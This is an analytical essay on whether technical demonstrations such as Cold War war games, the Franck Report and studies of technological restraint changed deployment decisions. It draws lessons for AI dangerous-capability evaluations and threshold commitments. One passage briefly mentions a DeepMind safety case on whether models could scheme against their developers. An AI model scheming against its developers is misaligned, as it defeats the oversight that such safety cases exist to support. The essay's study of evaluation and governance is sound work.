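# When technical demonstrations have persuaded decision-makers not to deploy a dangerous capability

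## What counts as a demonstration, and how to tell whether it changed a decision

A technical demonstration shows a decision-maker evidence of what a weapon or other technology would do. It can be a war game, a calculation, a hardware test, a staged attack or a briefing. Since the 1940s, scientists, engineers and military planners have used demonstrations to argue against technologies they thought dangerous. Leaders have sometimes held back from deploying them afterwards, but it is much harder to establish that the demonstration was the reason.

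The question matters for artificial intelligence because developers now routinely test their models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Nine of them state conditions under which they would halt a deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. These policies and rules assume that a bad test result will change what a company does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that an evaluation is worth doing only if its findings influence deployment decisions and the safeguards around them.

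AI testing has a short history, so most of the evidence on that assumption has to come from older technologies. Critics of such comparisons point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private firms develop and outsiders can barely detect. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and defended the practice. She argues that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings without close similarity, and that finding out a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Her argument seems right for concepts and warnings, but it gives much less support to using past cases to estimate probabilities. How often generals heeded war games is a poor guide to how often companies will heed tests, unless the two face similar pressures.

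### The terms

A demonstration is any presentation of technical evidence meant to show a decision-maker what a capability does. Proud Prophet, a war game the Pentagon ran in 1983, counts as one. A reactor accident doesn't count because nobody arranged it to inform anyone, though accidents are often an alternative explanation for a decision. The decision-maker is whoever has the authority to deploy, delay, restrict or withdraw the capability. Convincing an advisory committee or newspaper readers may help, but they don't have that authority. Deployment means putting a capability into service, whether by fielding a weapon, launching a vehicle, opening a voting system or giving people access to an AI model.

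A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer systems. An alignment evaluation tests how the model behaves, such as whether it stays within its instructions. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its instructions forbid an answer, so a reassuring result needs careful interpretation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that outside testers can tell these two cases apart more easily if the company shows them those instructions. Results can also become outdated, because a model that acquires new tools after its test may be able to do things that the testers never saw.

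A threshold commitment is a promise, made before testing, that a given result will trigger a given action. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form as a commitment that if a model turns out to have capability X, the developer will respond with measure Y. Under OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The company can therefore keep its promise and still sell a model that crosses the threshold, if it adds sufficient protections first.

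### Degrees of restraint

Restraint ranges from postponing a launch to abandoning an idea, and a demonstration can lead to a mild form of it without achieving what its makers wanted.

The strongest degree of non-deployment is never building the capability. Edward Teller, a physicist who championed the American hydrogen bomb, planned 10-gigaton weapons, each with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but they were never built, according to Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The next degree is building the capability but not putting it into service, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News described this as a choice not to release the model (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), while NPR described it as a delay (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). A capability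 can also be withdrawn after deployment. Italy, for example, had shut all four of its nuclear power plants by 1990.

Restriction gives access only to chosen users or for chosen purposes. AI developers have unusually fine-grained ways to do this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists hosted access (people use the model on computers that the developer or a partner controls), early release to selected users, publication of the model's weights with safeguards, and no publication of the weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Safeguarding is milder than restriction because it gives the general public access but adds protections such as filters and monitoring. Delay is the mildest because the capability is eventually released in the same form.

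This order is rough, because a twenty-year delay constrains more than a filter that users learn to evade within a week. Withdrawal can also be temporary. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster and later restarted some. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them, because other people already have copies.

### Five tests of influence

A leader who saw an alarming result and then held back may have held back for some other reason. Five tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

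1. The result reached the person or body that decided, directly or through advisers.
2. The decision came after the result.
3. The decision-maker, or records from the time, cite the result as a reason.
4. Rival explanations are weaker: cost, politics, accidents, or lack of need for the capability.
5. Similar cases in which nobody gave a demonstration went the other way.

Checking the order of events takes little effort and can show that an event influenced a decision less than it seems. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 reinforced a tightening of regulation that was already under way, though it looks like the event that ended reactor construction in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975, and many planned plants had fallen through before the accident, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by a research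 group that studies past technologies for lessons about AI. The order is harder to check when someone changes their mind in private. A minister who has quietly decided to cancel an expensive weapon may commission a study as cover, so that the study comes before the announcement but after the decision.

Citations of an event are better evidence that it changed a decision than timing is, though people cite whatever helps their case. Opponents of nuclear power still bring up Fukushima, and opponents of medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers bring up the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts gives two explanations, which could both be true. People may cite memorable events because they are useful in an argument, whatever actually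 persuaded them, or the events may have shaped what happened to the technology. He does not know how to separate the two.

A developer can formally cite a safety analysis without making clear whether it affected a deployment decision. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, about whether its models could scheme against their developers. Its policy allows external deployment of a model only after an acceptable assessment, and the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers still could not tell whether the company had used it in the deployment decision or had intended it as research. It would help to have a release memorandum like the one proposed in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which states the evidence behind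 its estimates and defines what would reopen the decision.

It is hard to tell whether a demonstration changed a decision, mainly because other explanations may also fit. Maas surveys dozens of technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, and finds that the motives included expected cost, doubts about feasibility, overlap with other technologies, institutional infighting, diplomatic bargaining and, in a few cases, real concern about risks or treaty commitments. Some of his attributions are open to challenge. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, but the poor batteries of the day may be enough to explain it. He also warns that observers can overlook genuine caution. Once a state has given up a weapon, they tend to assume that the weapon was never viable and that the state would otherwise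 have raced to build it.

The most convincing test would be to compare similar cases, but history seldom provides a clean comparison. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors while France went on getting about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, so the accident cannot have been sufficient by itself. Comparing Italy before and after the accident is also inconclusive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a study of nuclear power, describes how an Italian government elected in 2008 began planning new reactors and how 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum, after the accident. But 70–80% of voters had already taken the anti-nuclear side in 1987, after Chernobyl, so they might well have rejected the plan without Fukushima.

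A demonstration had no influence on a decision if its result never reached the decision-maker or arrived too late. If the result arrived in time and the decision-maker cited it, it probably contributed. One can conclude that the decision would have gone differently without it only if other explanations are weak or there is a good comparison case, and preferably both.

### Why famous cases give no success rate

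Judging every known case correctly would still not show how often demonstrations work, because successes are more likely to be recorded than failures. Suppose that experts give 200 demonstrations and 20 succeed, a true rate of 10%. Suppose also that historians record 80% of the successes, which make good stories, but only 10% of the failures, most of which are briefings after which nothing happened. The record then holds 16 successes and 18 failures, and someone who reads all 34 cases will conclude that demonstrations succeed 47% of the time.

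The distortion follows a simple rule:

recorded odds of success = true odds × (share of successes recorded ÷ share of failures recorded)

In the example, the true odds of success are 1 to 9 and successes are eight times as likely as failures to enter the record, so the recorded odds are 8 to 9. Dividing by eight would recover the true odds, but nobody knows the factor for real cases, and the answer depends heavily on it. If successes were only twice as likely as failures to enter the record, the same 16 successes and 18 failures would imply a true success rate of about 31% rather than 10%.

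The bias can also run the other way, because a prevented harm leaves little trace, while a warning that leaders ignored before a disaster gets an official inquiry. If historians in the invented example instead recorded 20% of the successes and 40% of the failures, the record would show 4 successes and 72 failures, a success rate of about 5%. Maas thinks that this second bias affects the history of restraint in general. He argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties more than unbuilt technologies, even though states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. However, his argument concerns restraint from any cause. A government can drop a weapons programme without any demonstration, so a long list of abandoned technologies does not imply a long list of successful demonstrations.

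Well-known cases can therefore show that a demonstration has sometimes changed a decision, and by what route. They cannot give the frequency.

### What the AI Impacts studies found

AI Impacts has studied restraint more broadly, through technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue but did not. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it searched for possible cases, chose promising ones and worked out what had held the technology back. The project selected only cases where restraint seemed to have succeeded, and it has no matching set of technologies that went ahead despite similar objections. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group had investigated and eleven plausible ones it had not.

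Nuclear power is one of the three. Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents turned voters against it in Germany and Italy. In the United States, increasingly strict rules made new plants prohibitively expensive. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the study, is uncertain why the American rules developed this way. The regulator may have had no incentive to see plants built, or activists may have deliberately pursued delay.

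Heninger also wrote the companion study of geoengineering, on proposals to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. He estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition has worked at three levels: research papers, outdoor experiments and deployment. Until 2006, a taboo kept scientific papers on the subject to one or two a year. After the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo, the number passed 50 a year by 2009. Resistance from climate scientists and environmental groups has continued to block outdoor experiments, and two attempts since 2010 came to nothing. Without experiments, large countries seem unwilling to go ahead. Heninger judges that two common arguments against geoengineering, that it would weaken other climate policy and that it needs global governance first, do not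 fully explain the restraint.

Opponents of geoengineering stopped it without having to demonstrate a catastrophe, because the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to proceed, and opponents kept them from gathering the evidence. Something similar happened with the third case, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The first such trial for a covid vaccine took place only after several vaccines had passed ordinary testing. Korzekwa attributes much of regulators' power to an asymmetry of blame, since they suffer if they approve something that goes wrong, get little credit if it goes well, and answer to nobody for refusing something good. He also concludes that social norms restrain technologies most strongly when enforceable regulation backs them, that scientists have particular leverage early on, and that limits on deployment also slow development, partly by keeping costs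 high.

Most of the twelve warning signs on the group's list, which are events that activists used to argue for restrictions, are accidents, scandals or outbreaks. The closest to a demonstration is the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. Measurements confirmed a predicted danger, and a treaty phasing out the responsible chemicals followed in 1987. Neither the harm an event did nor its relevance predicts the response very well. AI Impacts links Europe's lasting restrictions on genetically modified crops to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though it rates both as having low relevance to those crops. The suspicion that covid escaped from a laboratory has not significantly changed policy, although the pandemic killed millions.

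Heninger is less confident in the warning signs that lack a dedicated case study, and did not read some of the sources for them thoroughly. Korzekwa describes his own essay as "somewhat more confident than my beliefs". He is most unsure whether anyone was really tempted, because the benefits of more reactors or faster vaccine trials would have gone largely to the public, and it is unclear how much of them any company could have captured. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make restraint harder to sustain.

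## War games that ended in disaster, and what leaders did next

In a political-military war game, officials play the governments on each side of a crisis. Prussian officers used war games to try out tactics in the nineteenth century, but the political-military kind dates from the Cold War, when research organisations such as the RAND Corporation became interested in how leaders make decisions. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion with historians, describes one that the Pentagon ran in April 1964. A blue team represented the United States and South Vietnam, a red team represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and a yellow team represented communist China. The organisers gave the teams an opening scenario, and each team sent back its military and political moves. A control team of experts decided what the moves achieved, updated the scenario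 and asked for another round. A game usually covered two to four months of imagined events and ended with a discussion among all the players. The staff then wrote an after-action report for officials who had not taken part.

Playing may persuade people more than reading that report would, because players watch their own decisions go wrong. Someone who reads about a failed bombing campaign can suppose that he would have run it better, which is harder for a player who ordered the bombing himself. Games can also feel realistic. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed how realistic they were, according to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a review of research on war games. But War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal,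 cautions that scholars still disagree about how games affect policy. Learning happens mostly in individual players, and an organisation changes only if someone with authority pushes it to.

### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet is the best candidate for a game that changed nuclear policy, partly because the two officials who most needed to see the result were making the moves. Schelling had wanted to stage a superpower crisis game under President Kennedy, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling discussed the idea with Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, and General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The game would test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis, and the secretary and the chairman would both take part. Weinberger agreed but wanted to keep his role secret. He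 thought that players would behave differently if they knew, and that a leak would reveal the game to the Soviet Union at a tense time. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who helped create the game, therefore stood in for him. Ray Sitton, a retired air force general, stood in for John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones.

Preparation took a year and a half. Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere took part, and Schelling led the umpires. According to the Hoover Institution's archive, the designers built issues of interest to Weinberger into the scenario. The red team followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The blue team followed NATO's 1967 doctrine, which moved from direct defence to deliberate escalation to a general nuclear response,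 and used a modified version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war.

According to War Room, the war began when the Soviet side used a biological agent against Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible, then took up defensive positions along the border. The Warsaw Pact attacked, and NATO held, though only just in the north. Soviet forces used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases to reduce the number of aircraft attacking their tanks. When they started to break through anyway, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side replied in kind to stop NATO's reinforcements from reaching the front.

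The front then stabilised, but both sides moved to larger nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Western and Central Europe. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. They then used strategic weapons, which were aimed at military targets but also hit cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, and the fighting had spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. The continental United States was still untouched when Weinberger ordered the last stage of the doctrine: massive strikes on nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry. Half a billion people died in the game, although neither side's leaders had wanted a nuclear war. Games in 2004 and 2018 ended in a similar way.

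Paul Bracken, a strategist who served as the game's chronicler, makes the strongest claim about what happened next. He writes that Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out many strategic concepts that they found irresponsible or out of line with American capabilities. These included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The two men also saw the red team, playing the Soviet side, answer a limited nuclear strike with massive retaliation, although American planners had assumed such a strike would make the Soviets accept a ceasefire.

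If Bracken is right, the United States showed an unusual kind of restraint by keeping the weapons but giving up some of the plans for using them. The evidence is thin, though. The main witnesses, Bracken and Karber, both worked on the game, and the Pentagon has released the after-action report only with heavy cuts, which cover the findings and their real-world implications. According to one surviving passage, signals that seem clear to one side are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". That fits the main lesson Bracken says Weinberger drew, that American officials did not understand the dynamics of a crisis, but it doesn't confirm that anyone discarded a doctrine.

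The history of the war plans gives another reason to doubt the claim. *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, an analysis of declassified documents by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, describes launch under attack, a close relative of launch on warning, as virtually automatic in the early 1980s. Military planners regarded it as their decision, and Reagan gained a real choice about it only later in the decade. Genuinely limited attack options arrived in the late 1980s, after Weinberger had insisted on them. So it seems unlikely that the planners dropped launch on warning in the summer of 1983, and Weinberger clearly did not give up on limited strikes.

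A weaker version of Bracken's claim could still be true, in which Weinberger and Vessey stopped believing in these concepts but the plans stayed much the same. The game might also explain why Weinberger wanted smaller options. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, says that Soviet leaders could not have distinguished a "limited" strike under the old plan from a major attack, the sort of misunderstanding the game exposed. But the National Security Archive does not connect Weinberger's demand with the game, and he may have had other reasons for it.

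### What moved Reagan

Bracken also argues that Proud Prophet moderated the Reagan administration's thinking and rhetoric about nuclear war. It is unknown whether or when Weinberger briefed Reagan on the game. Reagan also had his own reasons for moderation. He had feared nuclear weapons for years before he took office and was looking for ways to abolish them. Before he became president, his advisers wondered whether he would order retaliation if warned of incoming Soviet missiles.

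Reagan had already seen other demonstrations, including his first full briefing on the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, on 26 February 1982. According to the briefing's outline, a massive Soviet attack would kill 80 million Americans if there were no civil defence. The outline was misleading in places. It listed an option to spare chosen locations, but planners had defined "city" in a way that meant the strike would have obliterated the cities anyway.

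The following week the Pentagon held Ivy League 82, an exercise in commanding a nuclear war. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, played the vice president. On the first day Reagan visited the White House Situation Room and saw a preview of the scenario, in which a Soviet attack turned much of the United States into "a sea of red". On the fourth day of play the Soviet Union attacked with 5,000 megatons and killed the president Rogers was playing. Helms, now in command, ordered a nuclear counterattack. On the last day Reagan telephoned the players and told them he prayed they would never have to use the procedures they had tested.

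Thomas Reed, the aide who managed the briefing, recalled that Reagan's questions showed he was trying to understand the "incredible consequences" of a nuclear exchange. Nobody knows what Reagan concluded. His diary for the first day of the exercise mentions only work on speeches, and in September 1982 he approved detailed arrangements for keeping the government running through a nuclear war. By the time he began to seek better relations with Moscow, he had also lived through the war scare of 1983, when Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. His administration dismissed their fear at first and took it seriously later. Mikhail Gorbachev then became a willing partner. With so many possible causes, there is little reason to single out a game he may never have heard about.

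The case that Proud Prophet influenced Weinberger and Vessey is stronger. They saw the result as it happened, and the rethinking that Bracken describes came afterwards. But in no available document from the time does either man cite the game as a reason to change policy. Ivy League 82 also ended in all-out nuclear war, and there is no report that the Pentagon threw out any doctrine as a result. According to one unsourced account, the players applauded when Helms gave his order. The comparison is rough, since Ivy League rehearsed procedures, and the Joint Chiefs called it a "no fault exercise" in which nobody would second-guess basic decisions. Proud Prophet probably changed what Weinberger and Vessey believed about nuclear war, but there isn't good evidence that it changed the war plans.

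### The Sigma games

Twenty years earlier, the Pentagon's war games on the conflict in South-East Asia had repeatedly ended badly for the United States, which went ahead with the war anyway. The ten games, known as the Sigma series, were played between 1962 and 1967. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the outcome hardly varied as the scenarios, rules and players changed. The blue team would try to bomb North Vietnam into submission, the bombing would fail, and the United States would end up in a long, costly war with severe political repercussions at home and abroad. In 1962 the red team explained that it had set out to win even if that took years, while blue had seemed to aim only at not losing.

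Ford, a CIA officer who was present at the April 1964 war game Sigma I-64, describes it in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The blue team, which included firm believers in air power, bombed North Vietnam hard, but the North absorbed the punishment and kept increasing its military pressure on the South. By the end, the blue team could either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or scale it down and lose prestige. Senior officials played a second version in September, with similarly depressing results.

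The games predicted the war remarkably well. According to the Hoover Institution's account, they had American marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, and the actual landing was on 8 March. They also correctly placed the start of a major bombing campaign in early spring 1965, and predicted mass protests and a force of more than 500,000 troops. But the agreement between the games is weaker evidence than it looks, because to some extent they repeated what the sceptics among the players already believed. Intelligence officers sat on several of the teams in April 1964, and their agencies already doubted that bombing would work. A month before that game, a group of officials under Robert Johnson of the State Department had reached the same conclusion in a written study.

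The games did persuade some people. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was contemplating air strikes when a recent war game had shown that they were ineffective. Others were dismissive. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, angrily claimed that someone had rigged the April game. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the results too pessimistic. McNamara, still defence secretary, objected that the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage.

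LeMay's side had a better argument than the charge of rigging. Mark Moyar, one of the historians on the Hoover Institution's panel, points out that the games mostly tested graduated pressure, in which each round of bombing is a little heavier than the last. The Joint Chiefs wanted a sudden, heavy blow. Moyar thinks the closest thing to a test of their approach came in 1972, when the United States bombed at full force and North Vietnam agreed to a peace. That is weak support for the approach, because South Vietnam fell within three years. But he is right that the failure of one strategy in a game does not refute a different strategy.

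Ball took the games as a reason to do less, but McCone could accept the same results and ask for more. In April 1965 McCone warned, as Ball might have, that sending ever more troops would not materially improve the chances of victory. Yet Ford reports that McCone wanted any bombing of the North to be sudden and on a large scale.

Playing the enemy did not always persuade leaders either. In *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Kempster (1985) reported Robert Johnson's recollections of a game in which General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam and made it clear that he would not have given in to American pressure. In November 1964 the Joint Chiefs, chaired by Wheeler, recommended air strikes on the North.

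It is uncertain whether the results reached President Lyndon Johnson. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they went further than McNamara. Robert Johnson told Kempster that the president had "probably" read his group's findings, including those from the game, but he was speaking two decades later.

It may not have mattered much. McCone sent the president his own warning in April 1965. Moyar argues that President Johnson expected a long and bloody war and chose it because he thought leaving would be worse, with one Asian country after another falling to communism. Robert Johnson admitted that his group could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. A president in that position could fully believe the forecast and still escalate, because the games showed the harm bombing would lead to but did not make withdrawal more acceptable.

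The games may also have helped delay a decision. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the November election. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war-gaming programme, suspects that the games served a similar purpose by keeping the Joint Chiefs occupied and away from the real decisions. That would explain why the Pentagon kept assigning such senior people to games whose results it ignored.

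Timing alone makes it very unlikely that the 1965 Sigma game influenced the president's main decision that year. He held his decisive meetings about sending more troops on 21 and 22 July, the game began on 26 July, and he announced the result on 28 July. The organisers had scheduled a debriefing of a few hours for senior officials, but it shrank to 30 minutes, and the game's director complained about this for three paragraphs in his final report.

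Secrecy contributed to the failure of the Sigma games, but they might have failed even if they had been public. Recent American games about a war over Taiwan have received wide press and television coverage, and members of Congress played in one. These games also end in a costly war that is hard to control and would run down American stocks of munitions. Schneider and Ganz wrote that, as of September 2024, the United States had not enlarged those stocks.

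### Japan's Total War Research Institute

One story of leaders ignoring a war game comes from Japan. In the summer of 1941, young officials and other promising recruits at the Total War Research Institute in Tokyo formed a mock cabinet and played through a war with the United States. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog post, repeats the usual version, in which the Institute concluded in late August that Japan would lose. An NHK television drama spread the story further in August 2025. In the synopsis given in MyDramaList's *Simulation*, the mock ministers conclude that Japan "will definitely lose" and bravely take the news to the real cabinet. MANTANWEB's *Ryuhei Matsuda plays Emperor Showa in NHK drama* reports that the drama is based on a best-selling non-fiction book by Naoki Inose.

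The mock ministers' own *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War* (1941) give a more complicated account, with letters in place of country names. In the game, Japan invaded E, evidently the Dutch East Indies, in November to seize resources. In December the mock war minister called for a surprise attack on A, evidently the United States. The mock cabinet was divided but adopted the premier's arguments for caution. It then met the Supreme Command, which demanded war and prevailed.

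In the game, air raids had burned down 32,000 houses in Tokyo by March 1942. The Japanese fleet later won a great battle against the American fleet, but American attacks grew fiercer. By July the ministers were arguing about whether the country could supply another war, against D, and the war minister's account ends with a decision to start that war.

The cabinet's list of decisions and the war minister's account both describe shortages of food, labour and shipping, along with doubts about how long Japan could keep fighting. Neither contains a verdict that Japan would lose, though a reader could easily infer one, and the players may also have spoken more bluntly when they presented their findings. The popular version leaves out that the mock cabinet went to war despite knowing about the shortages.

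The story usually ends with Hideki Tojo, the real war minister, thanking the players and dismissing their work as a desk exercise that left out the unpredictable side of war. The mock ministers' reports cannot confirm this because the players submitted them on 23 August, a few days before the briefing at which Tojo supposedly said it. His reply may be authentic, but it is not reliable evidence of how leaders respond to war games.

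Whatever Tojo said, the exercise did not stop the war. On 6 September Japan's leaders resolved to fight if negotiations had not succeeded by early October. American sanctions had cut off the country's oil, and its reserves would last about a year and a half of fighting. Some officials argued that Japan should therefore seize new supplies while it still could, and to them a forecast of growing weakness was a reason to attack sooner.

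### Twenty-six games

Famous games are a biased sample, so it helps to look at a larger set. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses the records of 26 political-military games to study why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States held these games between 1958 and 1972, some against nuclear opponents and some against non-nuclear ones. The players included senior officials and officers, and the records often preserve the discussions in which they explained their choices. Pauly found that the players also tended to decide against using nuclear weapons, and he sorted the reasons they gave.

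Fear of retaliation came up in 12 games. In nine, players said that nuclear weapons were not militarily useful or that conventional ones would work better. They worried about their reputation in eight. Ethical objections appeared in only three, and concern about setting a precedent in one. The organisers of one game, DETEX, deliberately made small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Senior players were much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

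Ludvik praises the study but finds several weaknesses in it. He considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable. The scenario descriptions are also very brief, and one is just "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that players did not use nuclear weapons. Players often gave several reasons, which makes it hard to tell which of them was enough by itself. Fear of retaliation was the only reason in five games, and lack of military usefulness was the only reason in one, Sigma I-64. Players also know that their choices in a game have no real consequences, so they might choose differently in a real crisis.

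These objections weaken Pauly's ranking of the reasons more than his broader finding that senior players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. That finding is hard to reconcile with Proud Prophet and Ivy League 82, which both ended in general nuclear war. The games date from different decades, but their design probably explains part of the difference. Proud Prophet tested existing war plans, and its blue team followed a doctrine whose last stage was a general nuclear response. Ivy League was meant as practice in carrying out the SIOP, so players refusing to fire would have defeated its purpose. The disaster in Proud Prophet is good evidence of where NATO's doctrine could lead, but weaker evidence that American leaders would have followed it to the end.

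A war game shows how particular people chose under particular assumptions, so anyone who dislikes the result can dispute the assumptions. Experimental war games, which run one scenario with many groups of players, can show whether a result was a fluke, but not whether the umpires were right. In the Sigma games, the umpires had to rule on how much bombing North Vietnam could endure, which was the very point LeMay and his critics disputed. Proud Prophet was open to the same kind of objection, because American officials and analysts played the Soviet leaders as they understood them. A believer in limited nuclear strikes could have argued that the real Soviet leaders would have stopped escalating, and no further game could have proved him wrong.

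## Scientists' reports against the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945 to 1950

Physicists can calculate much of what a weapon would do. Some of those who had built the atomic bomb used such calculations in reports to the American government, opposing a surprise attack on Japan in 1945 and a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Officials accepted most of the physics, but the scientists' case also depended on what Japan and the Soviet Union would do, and the scientists had no special authority on that question.

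### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished its main tasks for the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb. A committee of seven scientists there, chaired by the German refugee physicist James Franck, completed a report on 11 June, five weeks before the first nuclear test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. It predicted that an arms race would start no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, and that other countries might overcome the existing American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten.

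The committee estimated that within ten years, such a race might produce a bomb that weighed less than a ton and could destroy more than ten square miles. A country with ten tons of nuclear explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, and an attacker could easily choose a hundred areas of five square miles each whose loss would cripple the United States. Without an international agreement, the only protection would be to scatter the country's industry and population.

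The committee forecast the arms race well, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, but it underestimated the bomb's power. It expected explosions equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years' time, and the Nagasaki bomb reached about 21,000 tons within two months. This error weakened one of its arguments, that the first bombs would be too small and inefficient to break Japan's will to fight.

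The committee's recommendation depended on the prospects for international control. If control was possible, the United States should first explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, then the name for the wartime alliance. It could then offer to renounce the weapon. The committee did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards, if the allies and the American public approved. If control was unlikely, the committee thought even a display might be a mistake, because delaying it would lengthen the American lead.

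### Who read it

On 1 June, before Franck's committee had finished writing, the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise the president, recommended that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Its members had discussed and rejected a harmless demonstration over lunch the day before, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

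Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the report left out the lives the bomb might save, and that without the bomb's use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. But he also urged Stimson to study the report (Burr, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, 2005).

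It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. His assistant George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him on 26 June, but the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its advice five days earlier. According to the museum's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, President Truman apparently never heard that a display was an option. He also never saw a petition that Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, circulated among project scientists in July.

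Better access might not have helped. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee and had supported its recommendation. On 27 June he changed his mind and proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning. Historians disagree about whether he put this to Truman in person. He was far better placed than Franck to influence the decision, but the plan stayed the same.

The public first saw the Franck Report in May 1946, in a censored version. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered one sentence that the censors had blacked out. In it, the scientists feared that early, unannounced use of the bomb would make other nations see the United States as a "nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

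### The scientific panel's reply

The physicists Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer advised the Interim Committee. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they wanted the government to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it.

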